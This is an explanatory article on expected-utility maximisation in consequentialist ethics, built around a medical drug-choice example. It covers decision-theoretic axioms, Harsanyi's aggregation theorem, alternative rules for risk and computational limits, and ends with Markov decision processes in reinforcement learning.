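# Consequentialist decision rules as expected-utility maximisation: computational limits and uncertain utilities

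## Basic terms: consequences, utilities, probabilities and computing cost

Under a consequentialist decision rule, an agent chooses the act with the best consequences. Agents seldom know for certain what an act will lead to, so they need a way to weigh its possible outcomes. The usual way is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each act, and picks the act with the highest sum. Moral philosophers use this rule to work out what people ought to do, economists use it to model choice, and computer scientists use it to design programs that act over many steps and learn as they go. The rule can be hard to follow because the calculation may take too long, even with a computer, and the agent may not know which utilities to give the outcomes.

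### Consequentialism and act utilitarianism

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences, usually those of the act itself, but in some versions those of a motive or general rule behind it. For a consequentialist, the reason to keep a promise is the harm that breaking it would do, not the promise itself. The definition leaves open which consequences are good, so even an absurd theory can be consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

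Utilitarians hold that the good to promote is welfare. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, defines the most direct form of the view: an act is right exactly when nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more well-being in total. To apply the definition, take each act the agent could do, picture the whole world that would follow, and add up the lifetime well-being of every being in it that can have any, human or not, near or far, now or centuries on. The right acts are those whose worlds come top, and where several tie, the agent may do any of them. Because the comparison covers only the agent's own options, nobody acts wrongly by leaving undone some good that was out of reach. And because only the sum counts, an act that helps three people enormously can beat an act that helps thirty people slightly. (The old slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number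 gets this wrong.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, among them that pleasure is the only good, that equal benefits to different people count equally, and that the total good matters rather than the average per person. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can drop one and keep the rest.

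For decisions under uncertainty, it matters whether an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences or on those the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences decide the matter, even if nobody would blame her, but rightly if reasonably expected consequences do. Eggleston counts both views as act utilitarian. Someone who uses expected utility as the criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) takes the second view. Someone who takes the first can still use expected utility, but only as a decision procedure (a method for choosing what to do).

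### Welfare and the two meanings of utility

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a being's life goes for that being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts accounts of it into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better whether or not one enjoys or wants them. These theorists can disagree about the same case. If a man's family hides a fatal diagnosis from him, he may spend a cheerful last month. A hedonist will judge that month only by its pleasure and pain, but a desire theorist will count it as worse than it felt if he wanted above all to know the truth.

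Bentham used the word "utility" for a kind of usefulness, the property of an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). Economists went on to use it in two other senses, and people who confuse them make mistakes. In the first sense, utility is the amount of good a person gets, or her welfare. In the second, it is a number that represents preferences, so one thing has a higher utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. If a father would rather die than let his child die, his own death has the higher utility for him in the preference sense, whatever it does to his welfare.

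The two senses of "utility" can differ even for a person who cares only about herself. Broome's *Lessons from economics* shows this with an example involving risk. Suppose that each hour a woman spends on philosophy adds one unit of good to her day, and that she prefers one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none, which seems reasonable. If zero hours has a utility of 0, a utility function that represents this preference must give two hours less than twice the utility of one. The square root of the number of hours is one such function. It gives 0, 1 and about 1.41 for none, one and two hours, so the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71 and the sure hour has a utility of 1. Yet two hours are, by assumption, twice as good for her as one. Broome argues that economists who treat such a function as a measure of welfare assume, without noticing, that risk to a person's good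 is never bad for her. He calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. Broome allows that it has a theoretical defence, though not one that rests on the meaning of "utility".

It is safest to treat a utility as a number that someone assigns to an outcome, and to check each time whether the number measures welfare or represents preferences.

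### Expected utility and the drug case

A decision problem has three parts in the standard set-up, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lays out: acts, which the agent can choose between; states, which lie outside her control; and outcomes, which follow from an act and a state together. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

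where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. The rule is to do an act whose expected utility no other act exceeds.

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a medical case in 1991 that illustrates the formula. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reprints, a doctor called Jill treats a man with a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him and one will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

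In a variant of this case, the uncertainty is about the patient's condition rather than the drugs. He has condition 1 or condition 2, each with probability 0.5. Drug A brings partial relief in either condition. Drug B cures condition 1 but kills a patient who has condition 2. Drug C does the reverse. The utilities measure the patient's welfare, which is the only welfare at stake, and are 70 for partial relief, 100 for a cure and −1000 for death.

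| | Condition 1 (probability 0.5) | Condition 2 (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

For drug B the sum is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = 50 − 500 = −450, and the sum for drug C is the same. Drug A gives 70 in both conditions, so its expected utility is 70 and the doctor should prescribe it.

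She should prescribe A even though she knows it is not the best drug for this patient, since some other drug would cure him whichever condition he has. Jackson's central point is that the rule "do whatever is most likely to be the best act" is wrong, because it would require her to pick B or C and take an even chance of killing him.

The choice of drug depends little on the exact utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 90 for partial relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, which gives drug A an expected utility of 90 and each of the others 0. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gets 75 for drug A against 0. With partial relief at 70 and even odds, drug A has the highest expected utility as long as death has a utility below 40. The choice depends more on the probabilities. If *p* is the probability of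 condition 1, drug B has an expected utility of 100p − 1000(1 − p), or 1100p − 1000, which exceeds 70 only when *p* is above about 0.973. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure of condition 1 should therefore still prescribe A.

Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. Halving every utility in the drug case and adding 10 gives expected utilities of 45, −215 and −215, in the same order as before. But the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes do matter, so ranking the outcomes is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4,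 2 and 8, the outcomes are still in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

Probabilities change as evidence comes in, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. By definition, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H & E) / P(E). Since P(H & E) also equals P(E | H) × P(H), it follows that

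P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence E is observed, called the prior, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards, called the posterior. Suppose the walker, with her first set of utilities, looks out of the window. Dark clouds appear on 90 per cent of mornings before rain and on 15 per cent of mornings before a dry day. The probability of dark clouds is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.60, and the probability of rain given dark clouds is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. On a clear morning, the probability of rain is 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 1 under dark clouds and 8.5 under a clear sky, so she should take it if she sees dark clouds and leave it if the sky is clear.

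The probabilities in the formula may be the agent's own degrees of belief or the ones that her evidence supports, and these differ if she has judged her evidence badly. Philosophers also disagree over what P(o | a) stands for. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, so an act can score well just because it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theorists add up the probabilities of the states in which the act would lead to *o*. The two methods give different results in unusual cases, such as when a predictor has already guessed the agent's choice and has put money in a box, or left it empty, to match. They give the same result in the drug case, because a prescription is no evidence about which condition the patient has.

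### Computing cost

The drug case takes three short sums, but a real doctor has more drugs to choose from. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on one American website. A doctor could prescribe any two of them together, which makes about 288 million pairs, and there are more than two trillion possible triples. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger.

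Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces the theory at a salad bar. A customer who gives each ingredient a mark for taste and takes the ones with high marks needs one step per ingredient. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and be horrible together. To be sure of the best combination she may have to consider every one, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, or 34 years' work at one a second. If she could judge a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take her 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

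Marking the ingredients one by one takes polynomial time because the number of steps grows like *n*. Growth like *n*² or *n*³ would also count as polynomial. Checking every combination takes exponential time because each new ingredient doubles the work. Faster machines help very little with exponential growth, since a computer a thousand times as fast lets the customer add only about ten ingredients. Theorists therefore count steps rather than seconds, usually for the worst case. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise.

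| Term | Meaning | Everyday illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time | Does the shopping cost more than the cash in your purse? Add up the prices. |
| NP | Yes-or-no questions where, if the answer is yes, a computer can check a solution in polynomial time | Can a host seat the guests at three tables with no two enemies at the same one? A plan may be hard to find, but anyone can check it quickly. |
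| NP-hard | Problems at least as hard as everything in NP: a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP | Which things should a traveller pack to get the most use out of a bag with a weight limit? |
| PSPACE | Yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns to name a town from a list, each starting with the last letter of the one before, with no repeats. Can the first player force a win? A patient person can try every line of play on one sheet of paper, rubbing out as she goes. |
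| Undecidable | Questions that no algorithm answers correctly in every case | Will this frozen program ever finish? Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for all programs. |

Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. "PSPACE-hard" is defined in the same way as "NP-hard", and a problem is "complete" for a class if it is hard for that class and belongs to it. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it, so a proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is intractable only if we assume they differ. Hardness describes how the computation needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, so small cases can still be easy. For example, a traveller with five things to pack has at most 32 combinations to try.

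### Three ways to fail

Feldman points out that to work out expected utilities, a person needs to know her alternatives, every possible outcome of each, and the value and probability of every outcome. She must then multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the products for each alternative. So an agent who tries to do what is best can fail because she doesn't know the facts, can't compute the answer, or doesn't know what the outcomes are worth.

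In the drug case, the doctor does not know which condition her patient has, so she gives him a drug worth 70 units of welfare, 30 fewer than the drug that would have cured him. Probabilities let her act sensibly despite this ignorance. But she may also lack good probabilities, or may never have heard of a fourth drug that would cure both conditions.

Suppose instead that she has a perfect database of the effects of every combination of the 24,000 drugs on every condition, including all the probabilities and utilities. She has all the information she needs, but if she can only use it by reading through the entries, finishing would take far longer than her patient's lifetime.

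Not knowing what the outcomes are worth can make it just as hard to choose. Suppose a specialist puts the probability of condition 1 at 0.98, so that drug B has an expected utility of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1000 = 78. The doctor should prescribe B if partial relief is worth 70, but A if it is worth 90, the figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses. Even if she knew everything about the course of the disease, she might not know whether a lasting itch lowers a patient's welfare by 10 points or 30. If the utilities represent preferences instead of welfare, she also has trouble comparing two patients who need the same scarce drug. A utility of 70 for one patient and 70 for the other come from separate sets of preferences, and the formula gives no reason to treat them as equal.

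## Why a utilitarian would maximise expected utility

A utilitarian wants the world to contain as much welfare as possible. That aim involves no probabilities, so a utilitarian needs an argument to get from "do what will in fact be best" to "maximise expected utility".

### Actual and expected consequences

The first argument comes from the drug case. If actual consequences decide what is right, the doctor certainly acts wrongly by prescribing A, because she knows it is not the best drug. But hardly anyone would tell her to prescribe B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would blame her for prescribing B even if she got lucky and cured the patient. She also can't follow the instruction "give him the drug that will cure him", because she doesn't know which drug that is. So in at least one important sense of "ought", she ought to prescribe A, and what she ought to do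 in that sense depends on her beliefs or her evidence.

Some consequentialists, including Feldman, still judge acts by their actual outcomes and use expected utility, if at all, only as a decision procedure. Others compromise by holding that an agent ought to do what will in fact be best, but ought to try to do what has the highest expected value.

One objection to the actual-outcome standard relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". PhilPapers' bibliography *Objective and subjective consequentialism* includes work on Frances Howard-Snyder's argument that people sometimes cannot do what will have the best consequences. Her example is a novice playing chess against a world champion. The novice can physically make every move of some winning game, but it would be odd to say that she can win. A defender of actual outcomes may answer that the doctor can hand over the right bottle and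 just doesn't know which one it is. Whether that answer works depends on whether "can" includes knowing how.

A bigger difficulty is that the actual-outcome standard gives the doctor no reason to prefer A to B, since A is certainly wrong and B may be right. Its defenders have to add that some wrong acts are worse than others. Drug A falls short of the best drug by 30 points. Drug B falls short by 0 or 1,100 with equal probability, so its expected shortfall is 550. A doctor who minimises expected shortfall will choose A. She will always make the same choice as someone who maximises expected utility, because the welfare that the best drug would bring doesn't depend on what she does. Defenders of either standard therefore need a reason to weight outcomes by their probabilities.

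### Long runs of choices

The oldest reason for maximising expected utility is that gains and losses average out. By the law of large numbers, an agent who faces an endless series of independent gambles, and always takes the one with the highest expected value, will almost certainly do better than she would under any given alternative rule. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) reports a general consensus that this argument fails. Nobody faces an endless series, and it is unclear why someone who will make only a few choices should care how she would fare in one.

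Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, offers a version for finite series. He argues that the usual defences of maximising expected moral value don't favour it over more cautious rules, but that all except the most risk-averse agents would want us to maximise it consistently across a large series of decisions. Suppose that a rescue service faces the same choice 100 times: save one person for certain, or take an even chance of saving three. If it always plays safe, it saves 100 people. If it always gambles, it saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is less than 1 in 2,000. Even a cautious director would prefer always gambling to always playing safe. If she should make each choice by the policy that is best for the whole series, she should gamble each time.

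This argument works well for the rescue service. It is weaker for a choice whose stakes are far larger than everything else in the series, because the other results are too small to offset a bad outcome.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Most decision theorists rely on a different argument, which applies to a single choice. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions must rank her options by their expected utility, for some assignment of utilities. The conditions, or axioms, are about prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms:

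- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A doctor who cannot compare a lasting itch with a one per cent risk of death, and does not regard them as equally good either, violates this axiom.
- **Transitivity.** If she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. She prefers a cure to partial relief and partial relief to death, so she must accept some risk of death, however tiny, for the chance of a cure.
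- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, and someone mixes the same chance of Z into both, she still prefers the mixture with X in it. Suppose that she prefers drug A to drug B, and then learns that the patient has an even chance of recovering before he needs either. She should still prefer A for the case where he needs a drug.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences between gambles. If death has a utility of 0 and a cure has a utility of 1, the utility of partial relief is the probability *s* at which she is indifferent between relief for certain and a gamble that cures with probability *s* and otherwise kills. On the scale of 70 for relief, 100 for a cure and −1000 for death, *s* is 1070/1100, or about 0.973, which is also how sure of condition 1 she had to be before drug B became the better choice. Suppose that she also values a cure that leaves a scar as much as a 0.99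 chance of a cure with death otherwise. To value an even chance of relief or a scarred cure, she can, by Independence, swap each outcome for the gamble that she values equally. She then has a 0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.981 chance of a cure and otherwise death. That probability is by definition the utility of the whole prospect, and it is also the average of the two utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an argument of this kind to show that the expected-utility formula follows from repeated substitution and the ordinary rules for combining probabilities.

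The theorem does not imply that people calculate expected utilities in their heads, or that their preferences are decent, since a poisoner could satisfy all four axioms. The resulting utilities also need not measure welfare or any other good. Tarsney describes someone who cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more, and values every life equally. The axioms require her to maximise the expectation of some function that increases with the number of lives saved, but that function need not be the number itself. She could give saving *n* lives a utility of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 0.5 for one life, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. She would then choose a 0.51 chance of saving ten people (expected utility 0.5095) over a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand (0.5). The axioms allow this choice, though Tarsney thinks it obvious that a full theory of choice should forbid it.

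He therefore separates two views, both called maximising expected utility. On the primitive view, ethics first determines how good each outcome is, and the agent then maximises the expectation of that goodness. On the axiomatic view, the agent's ranking of prospects comes first, and the utilities merely represent it. The theorem supports the axiomatic view, but a utilitarian who multiplies probabilities by amounts of welfare holds the primitive one.

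### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians also need a reason to add up the welfare of different people. Bentham told his readers to "sum up", but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in his work to justify summing, and little more in Mill's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises that don't mention one. In the version that Greaves and others use, which concerns what is good for people and not what they prefer, there are three premises:

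1. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person satisfies them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the *ex ante* Pareto principle. "*Ex ante*" means that it applies to people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.)

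One prospect is therefore better overall than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher, given suitable units for each person's utility scale. The theorem applies only to a fixed population, so it does not cover choices about how many people will exist.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum for two people, Ann and Bob, who are sharing out fruit, but the same steps work if Ann and Bob are patients with the skin complaint. Each can recover, get partial relief or die, and relief is as good for each of them as a 0.973 chance of recovery and a 0.027 chance of death. On the overall scale, the outcome where both recover has utility 1 and the outcome where both die has utility 0. Let *w* be the overall utility if Ann recovers and Bob dies, and *v* the overall utility if Bob recovers and Ann dies. The task is to find *x*, the overall utility if Ann gets relief and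 Bob recovers.

A coin toss could decide what happens to Ann and Bob in two ways. In the joint toss, heads means that Ann gets relief and Bob recovers, and tails means that both die. In the split toss, heads means that Ann gets relief and Bob dies, and tails means that Ann dies and Bob recovers. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of relief or death, and Bob an even chance of recovery or death. Neither person has any reason to care which toss takes place, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall.

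The joint toss has an overall utility of 0.5*x*. To value the split toss, take the outcome where Ann gets relief and Bob dies. Bob's fate is settled, so the Pareto principle lets Ann's ranking decide: the outcome is as good as a 0.973 chance that Ann recovers while Bob dies, with both dying otherwise. Its overall utility is therefore 0.973*w*. The split toss as a whole has a utility of 0.5 × 0.973*w* + 0.5*v*. Setting the two tosses equal gives

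x = 0.973w + v

which is Ann's utility (0.973) times a weight, plus Bob's utility (1) times a weight. The same reasoning works for any other pair of outcomes, so the overall utility is always a weighted sum.

The three premises do not determine the weights. If recovery would leave Ann exactly as well off as Bob, and death would be equally bad for both, then an impartial judge will set *w* equal to *v*. Both weights are then 0.5, and *x* is about 0.986. On the drug-case scale, this amounts to adding Ann's 70 to Bob's 100. Setting the weights equal in this way assumes that we can compare how well off two people are, which is a separate problem.

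People read the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism because someone who rejects the sum must reject a premise. Suppose a health minister wants to add a bonus for equality to the total. To defend it, she must claim either that the overall ranking may violate an axiom or that one prospect can be better than another although it is better for nobody.

### Utilities or welfare?

Harsanyi's theorem yields a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians want a sum of welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi never justified equating the two. Weymark (2005) argues in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, meaning it concerns only order, while utilitarianism needs utilities that also measure the size of differences.

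Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, the utilities add up to 3.16. Harsanyi's sum then favours the equal outcome, although total welfare is 10 in both. Ranking outcomes by this sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it is compatible with all of Harsanyi's premises.

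Harsanyi saw no problem and, in a passage that Greaves quotes, accused Sen of an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" because Sen would accept the utilitarian formula but refuse to call the quantities in it welfare. Greaves argues that Harsanyi had a better answer available. Someone who orders a box "twice as big" may mean twice the width, surface or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks that "welfare" was just as unsettled before decision theory. People could say that one life went better than another, but they had never fixed what makes one gain in welfare twice another. Harsanyi proposed a unit, and with that unit the utilitarian formula follows from his premises. Greaves concedes that Sen and Weymark would be right if "welfare" already referred to some other measure, such as a count of the just-distinguishable steps of pleasure between two states.

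Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add assumptions to the theorem to make its conclusion utilitarian. According to Greaves, who discusses an earlier draft, they introduce a separate measure of welfare and adopt axioms that make it agree with the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. She replies that if "welfare" has no settled unit, the new measure is meaningless.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen about the logic. To get utilitarianism, they say, Harsanyi needs Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that a prospect is better for a person exactly when her expected welfare is higher. They find some indirect support for it, because the theorem implies, given impartiality, that the same attitude to risk applies to everyone, and neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. That is a weak reason to think that a person does equally well with 50 units of welfare for certain and with an even chance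 of 100 or nothing. But anyone who accepts the premises and impartiality, and who thinks caution about one person's welfare is reasonable, must also give priority to the worse off when comparing different people. To simply add up welfare across people, one must be neutral about risks to each person's welfare. The drug-case sums rely on that neutrality, since they multiply probabilities by welfare.

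### One cure for two patients

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's first premise. He imagined a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and asked whether it should give the good to one of them or toss a coin. The same question arises if Ann and Bob both have condition 1 but the pharmacy has only one dose of drug B, so one of them will get drug A. If the doctor gives B to Ann, Ann's utility is 100 and Bob's is 70, for a total of 170. If she tosses a coin, the total is 170 whichever way it lands, so the expected total is also 170. Independence therefore requires her to be indifferent between giving B to Ann and tossing a coin. Many people think she should toss the coin, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

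Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, built a theory for people who think so. They keep the Pareto principle and assume that each person's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but they drop Independence for society as a whole. Instead, they assume that if two options are equally good for society, and some people prefer one while others prefer the other, an even lottery between them is strictly better than either. With a few further conditions, they prove that social welfare must be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For Ann and Bob, one such function is the product of their expected utilities. Giving B to Ann scores 100 × 70 = 7,000. The coin toss gives each an expected utility of 85 and scores 85 × 85 = 7,225.

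Harsanyi maintained his position, arguing in 1975 that giving artificial lotteries a moral role would lead to very counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call this argument cogent, although they reject its conclusion. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) held that the sure-thing principle, a close relative of Independence, is among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". Preferring the toss also raises a practical problem. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the doctor again has a choice between giving her the drug and tossing a coin. If tossing is always better, the doctor will never treat anyone. To stop tossing, she has to take into account the toss she has already made.

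Broome and others reply on Harsanyi's behalf by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. If Bob loses 5 points of welfare when the doctor passes him over without a chance, then giving B directly to Ann totals 165 and the toss still totals 170. The doctor should therefore toss the coin, and doing so violates no axiom. This seems right if Bob really would suffer from the slight. It is less convincing if he never finds out and the 5 points were added only to get the answer people wanted. The reply also causes trouble for the proof, which needs to combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob, because "Bob lost a fair toss" cannot be combined with an outcome in which nobody tossed a coin.

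### Other rules for risk

Consequentialists who doubt the axioms can choose among several rivals.

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. John Rawls made it famous by arguing that people who did not know which place in society they would occupy would use it to choose their institutions. In a separate theorem, Harsanyi had already considered a chooser with the same sort of ignorance, but one who gave each place equal probability and maximised expected utility, and so he arrived at a sum of utilities. In the drug case, maximin favours A because its worst outcome is 70. It still favours A if the doctor is 99.9999 per cent sure of condition 1, since the worst outcome of B is still death. This violates Continuity, and a doctor who followed maximin consistently could hardly prescribe anything.

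**Risk-weighted expected utility**, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, gives the worst case extra weight but still counts the other outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(p) = p², drug B, with a 0.98 probability of the better outcome, scores −1000 + 0.98² × 1100 = 56.4, so the doctor prescribes A, although B has the higher expected utility.

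Risk-weighting violates Independence. Suppose that the patient has an even chance of recovering before he needs any drug, and that the doctor must plan ahead. The plan "A if he needs it" scores 70 + 0.5² × 30 = 77.5. The plan "B if he needs it" leads to a cure with probability 0.99 and scores −1000 + 0.99² × 1100 = 78.1. So she plans to prescribe B, but if he does need a drug, she then prefers A. Defenders of Independence regard such a reversal as irrational. A defender of risk-weighting can say that she was right to take more risk when a good result was more likely overall, but must then explain whether she should stick to the plan.

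Tarsney proposes a decision rule based on **stochastic dominance**. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of payoff and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails and another pays $1 if it lands heads. The $2 ticket dominates, even though the $1 ticket does better if the coin lands heads. Almost every decision theorist agrees that nobody should choose a dominated option. Tarsney goes further and suggests that an agent may choose any option that isn't dominated.

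| Rule | Condition 1 has probability 0.5 | Probability 0.98 | Probability 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | A | B | B |
| Maximin | A | A | A |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | A | A | B |
| Stochastic dominance alone | A, B or C | A or B | A or B |

On its own, Tarsney's rule is far too permissive, because it would let the doctor take an even chance of killing a man with a rash. But Tarsney shows that the rule becomes much stricter for an agent who cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is. Suppose the doctor's uncertainty about everything except this patient follows a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak and slowly thinning tails, with half of the probability within about 70 points of the centre. At even odds, drug A gives a 5.0 per cent chance that the world's total will be at least 300 points above the centre, while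 drug B gives only 3.4 per cent. A also gives the better chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates B and she must prescribe it.

Tarsney wants such a rule mainly because expected value can make tiny probabilities decisive. Nick Bostrom calculated that if there is even a one per cent chance of a future with 10⁵² lives, cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more, in expected lives, than saving a billion people. An option whose advantage depends on such a tiny probability of an enormous payoff needs far more background uncertainty to become dominant, so an agent may decline it while still following expected value in ordinary cases. The rule's weakness is that the right treatment for a rash depends on how unsure the doctor is about the rest of the universe. If she cares only about her patient, the rule permits all three drugs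 at even odds.

### The extra premises

A utilitarian could adopt any of these rivals and still hold that welfare is the only good. To reach the rule of maximising expected welfare, she needs at least three premises besides consequentialism:

1. What she ought to do, in the sense that guides her choice, depends on how likely the outcomes are, and she has a probability for each of them.
2. Her ranking of prospects satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Besides the friends of maximin and risk-weighting, people who believe in infinite values usually deny this, because they reject Continuity, and so do people who think that some goods are incomparable.
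3. Utility rises in proportion to total welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a total utilitarian who accepts the axioms could maximise the expectation of any increasing function of the total.

The premise about proportion has the least support. The axioms don't address it, Harsanyi's theorem links it to how inequality is treated but doesn't establish it, and Zhao's argument supports it mainly for choices that belong to a long series of similar ones. If the utilitarian also wants to derive, rather than assume, that welfare should be summed across people, she needs the Pareto principle, impartiality and the axioms applied to each person's good.

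A person can maximise expected utility without being a consequentialist. For example, someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself can give a lower utility to any outcome in which she has broken one, and then maximise expected utility.

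## Choosing over time while learning: Bayesian reinforcement learning

In the drug case, the doctor makes one choice based on fixed evidence. Real doctors order tests, watch how a patient responds and change the treatment, so each choice affects what they will know and what they can do later. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, programs learn from experience how to collect as much reward as they can. Researchers there have worked out how to maximise expected utility over a sequence of choices.

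### Markov decision processes

The basic model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and a reward R(s, a) for taking *a* in *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, prefer policies to fixed lists of actions because a list seldom runs as expected when actions have uncertain effects.

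The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many models multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over *a* of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. An agent with a limited number of steps can calculate these values by working backward from the last step.

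Take a patient whose rash is either flaring or clear each week, and stays clear once it has cleared. A clear week gives him 10 units of welfare and a flaring week 6. A mild cream clears a flare by the following week with probability 0.4. A strong cream does so with probability 0.9, but it stings, which costs him 3 units. With γ = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

- **One week left.** The cream can't help in time, so the mild one is better, by 6 to 3.
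- **Two weeks left.** The mild cream gives 6 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 13.6. The strong one gives 3 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 12.6.
- **Three weeks left.** Clear skin next week is now worth 20 and a flare 13.6. The strong cream gives 3 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 13.6 = 22.36, and the mild one 22.16.

So the doctor should start with the strong cream if she has three weeks, and with the mild one if she has two.

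### Hidden states and beliefs

An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state, but in the drug case the patient's condition is hidden from the doctor. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the action and the state it leads to. The agent then keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything it has seen and done.

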